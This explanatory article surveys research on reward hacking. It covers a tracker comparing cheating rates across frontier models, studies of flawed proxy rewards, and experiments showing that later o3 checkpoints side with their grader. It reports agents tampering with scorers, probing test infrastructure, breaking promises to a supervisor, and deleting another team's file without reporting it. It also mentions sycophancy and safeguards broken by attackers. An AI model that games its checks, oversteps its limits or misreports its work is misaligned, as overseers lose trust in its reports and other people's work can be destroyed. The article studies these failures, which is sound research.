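An agent can understand a rule and still break it, as in reward hacking, where it satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its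 purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

The table combines rates from the tracker's home page with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

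| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The newest models from the leading developers cheat least. Their greater ability may be the reason, but the developers with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training. Safety training also differs between developers in Plaut's comparison of existing models.

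Differences in ability are too small to explain some of the gaps in safety. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the general Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026) with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 cheats about five times as often as the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so unless that update made the model much more capable, most of the difference must have another cause. Safeguards against misuse also vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attackers could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

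Comparing models from one developer removes part of this problem. Among Google DeepMind's models, the cheating rate fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, but the company's safety training may also have changed between generations. A more capable agent also has less to gain from cheating, because it can finish more tasks honestly. Gray Swan could separate ability from restraint by reporting the cheating rate on tasks that no model can complete honestly.

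In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) changed only the instructions, leaving the models' abilities the same. The experiment gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. One had no rule against cheating, one told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. However, the instructions made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

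These results also show how cheating can create a false tradeoff between safety and performance. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. If an instruction stopped all the cheating and changed nothing else, the pass rate would fall by about 15 points, which would look like a loss of performance even though the models would solve just as many tasks honestly as before.

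Measured cheating rates also depend on how much cheating the evaluators detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions in its own tests, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cheating. If more capable agents cheat in ways that are harder to notice, their measured rate could fall while their true rate stays the same.

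### Agents trained on flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants, and scored them on the true reward. They tested nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In each simulation, they increased the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

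The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from a side road, which slows the other cars a little, while larger networks stop the car from merging at all.

A hypothetical example shows how stopping one car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy here. If 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second after the merge, the average is 20. If one car stands still and the other 19 travel at 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

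The larger network could still have let the car merge. Since it can represent at least as many policies as a smaller one, its best possible true reward should be no lower. The frontier therefore stayed where it was or moved outward, and the flawed reward led the agent to a point further below it. The sudden drop occurs when training starts to find the policy that exploits the flaw.

A fall in true reward did not always make the system more dangerous. In the insulin simulation, the proxy covered only the patient's health, while the true reward counted the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. In the COVID-19 simulation, a larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but it earned less true reward because early restrictions could be politically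 damaging. In both cases the system failed to do what the designer wanted, but the patient and the public were physically no worse off.

A flawed reward also does not always cause a drop in the true reward. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded networks for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Another proxy in the same game under-penalised jerky movement, and with it the true reward fell with longer training but not with a larger network.

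The drops are hard to predict from early results. The proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated in most of the simulations, even where optimising the proxy later reduced the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported in detail did little better than guessing in at least one case.

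Flawed rewards have a similar effect on language models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no teammate's work to copy, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid varied what the agents saw, so this increase comes from the incentive and the example rather than from greater ability.

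### Later checkpoints that side with the grader

Training may also teach a model to pursue reward in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, when the developer or users want something else. The tests used four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

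The difficulty is that a model that serves its grader and one that serves its users behave identically when both want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each checkpoint. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos that imply, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents imply the reverse. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks that did not mention these preferences. The measure is:

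gap = logit(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when users prefer them)

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during training whenever the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. Training therefore increased the influence of the grader in particular. The increase was clear on short programming problems but small or uncertain on some other tests.

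A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gap calculated by the same formula.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
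| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was less honest than the earlier one under one set of documents and more honest under the other. More training had made its behaviour depend much more on what the grader seemed to reward. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before seeing any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

Later checkpoints are also more capable, so the increase could have other causes. Højmark and colleagues found that it wasn't explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer. A comparison between models closer in ability points the same way. On one coding-style choice, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The results may not apply to the released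 o3, which went through further training.

### Where the three explanations fail

The table sets out what each explanation predicts, with one result that fits it and one that does not.

| What safety depends on | Predicted effect of capability | A result that fits | A result that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Safer | Capable models recognise moral norms better | Opus 4.8's advice was no safer than Sonnet 4.6's |
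| Restraint | No fixed effect | Instructions cut cheating without changing the models | Sycophancy rose steadily with capability |
| A reward that pays for violations | Less safe | Larger networks stopped a car from merging | Four of nine flawed rewards did no harm as networks grew |

More capable models may be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring a user's opinion from the text and continuing in the same direction. If so, better understanding makes this kind of safety worse. Sycophancy could also be a rewarded violation, since people who compare answers may prefer the one that agrees with them. But that may be a weaker explanation, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation (−65.6%) in base models, which had not yet been trained as chat models.

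It is also hard to tell restraint from reward-seeking. The late o3 checkpoint kept most of its promises when its grader seemed to reward honesty, and it would have looked restrained in an ordinary test. Similarly, a model with a low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker might avoid cheating in general, or only where it expects a penalty. Repeating the test on copies of the model trained with contrasting documents would help distinguish the two.

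A lower rate of violations does not guarantee less harm, because each violation may do more harm. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could do more damage by cheating even if they cheat no more often. If a new model cheats in 1% of runs instead of 4%, but each case does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per run is 2.5 times as high.
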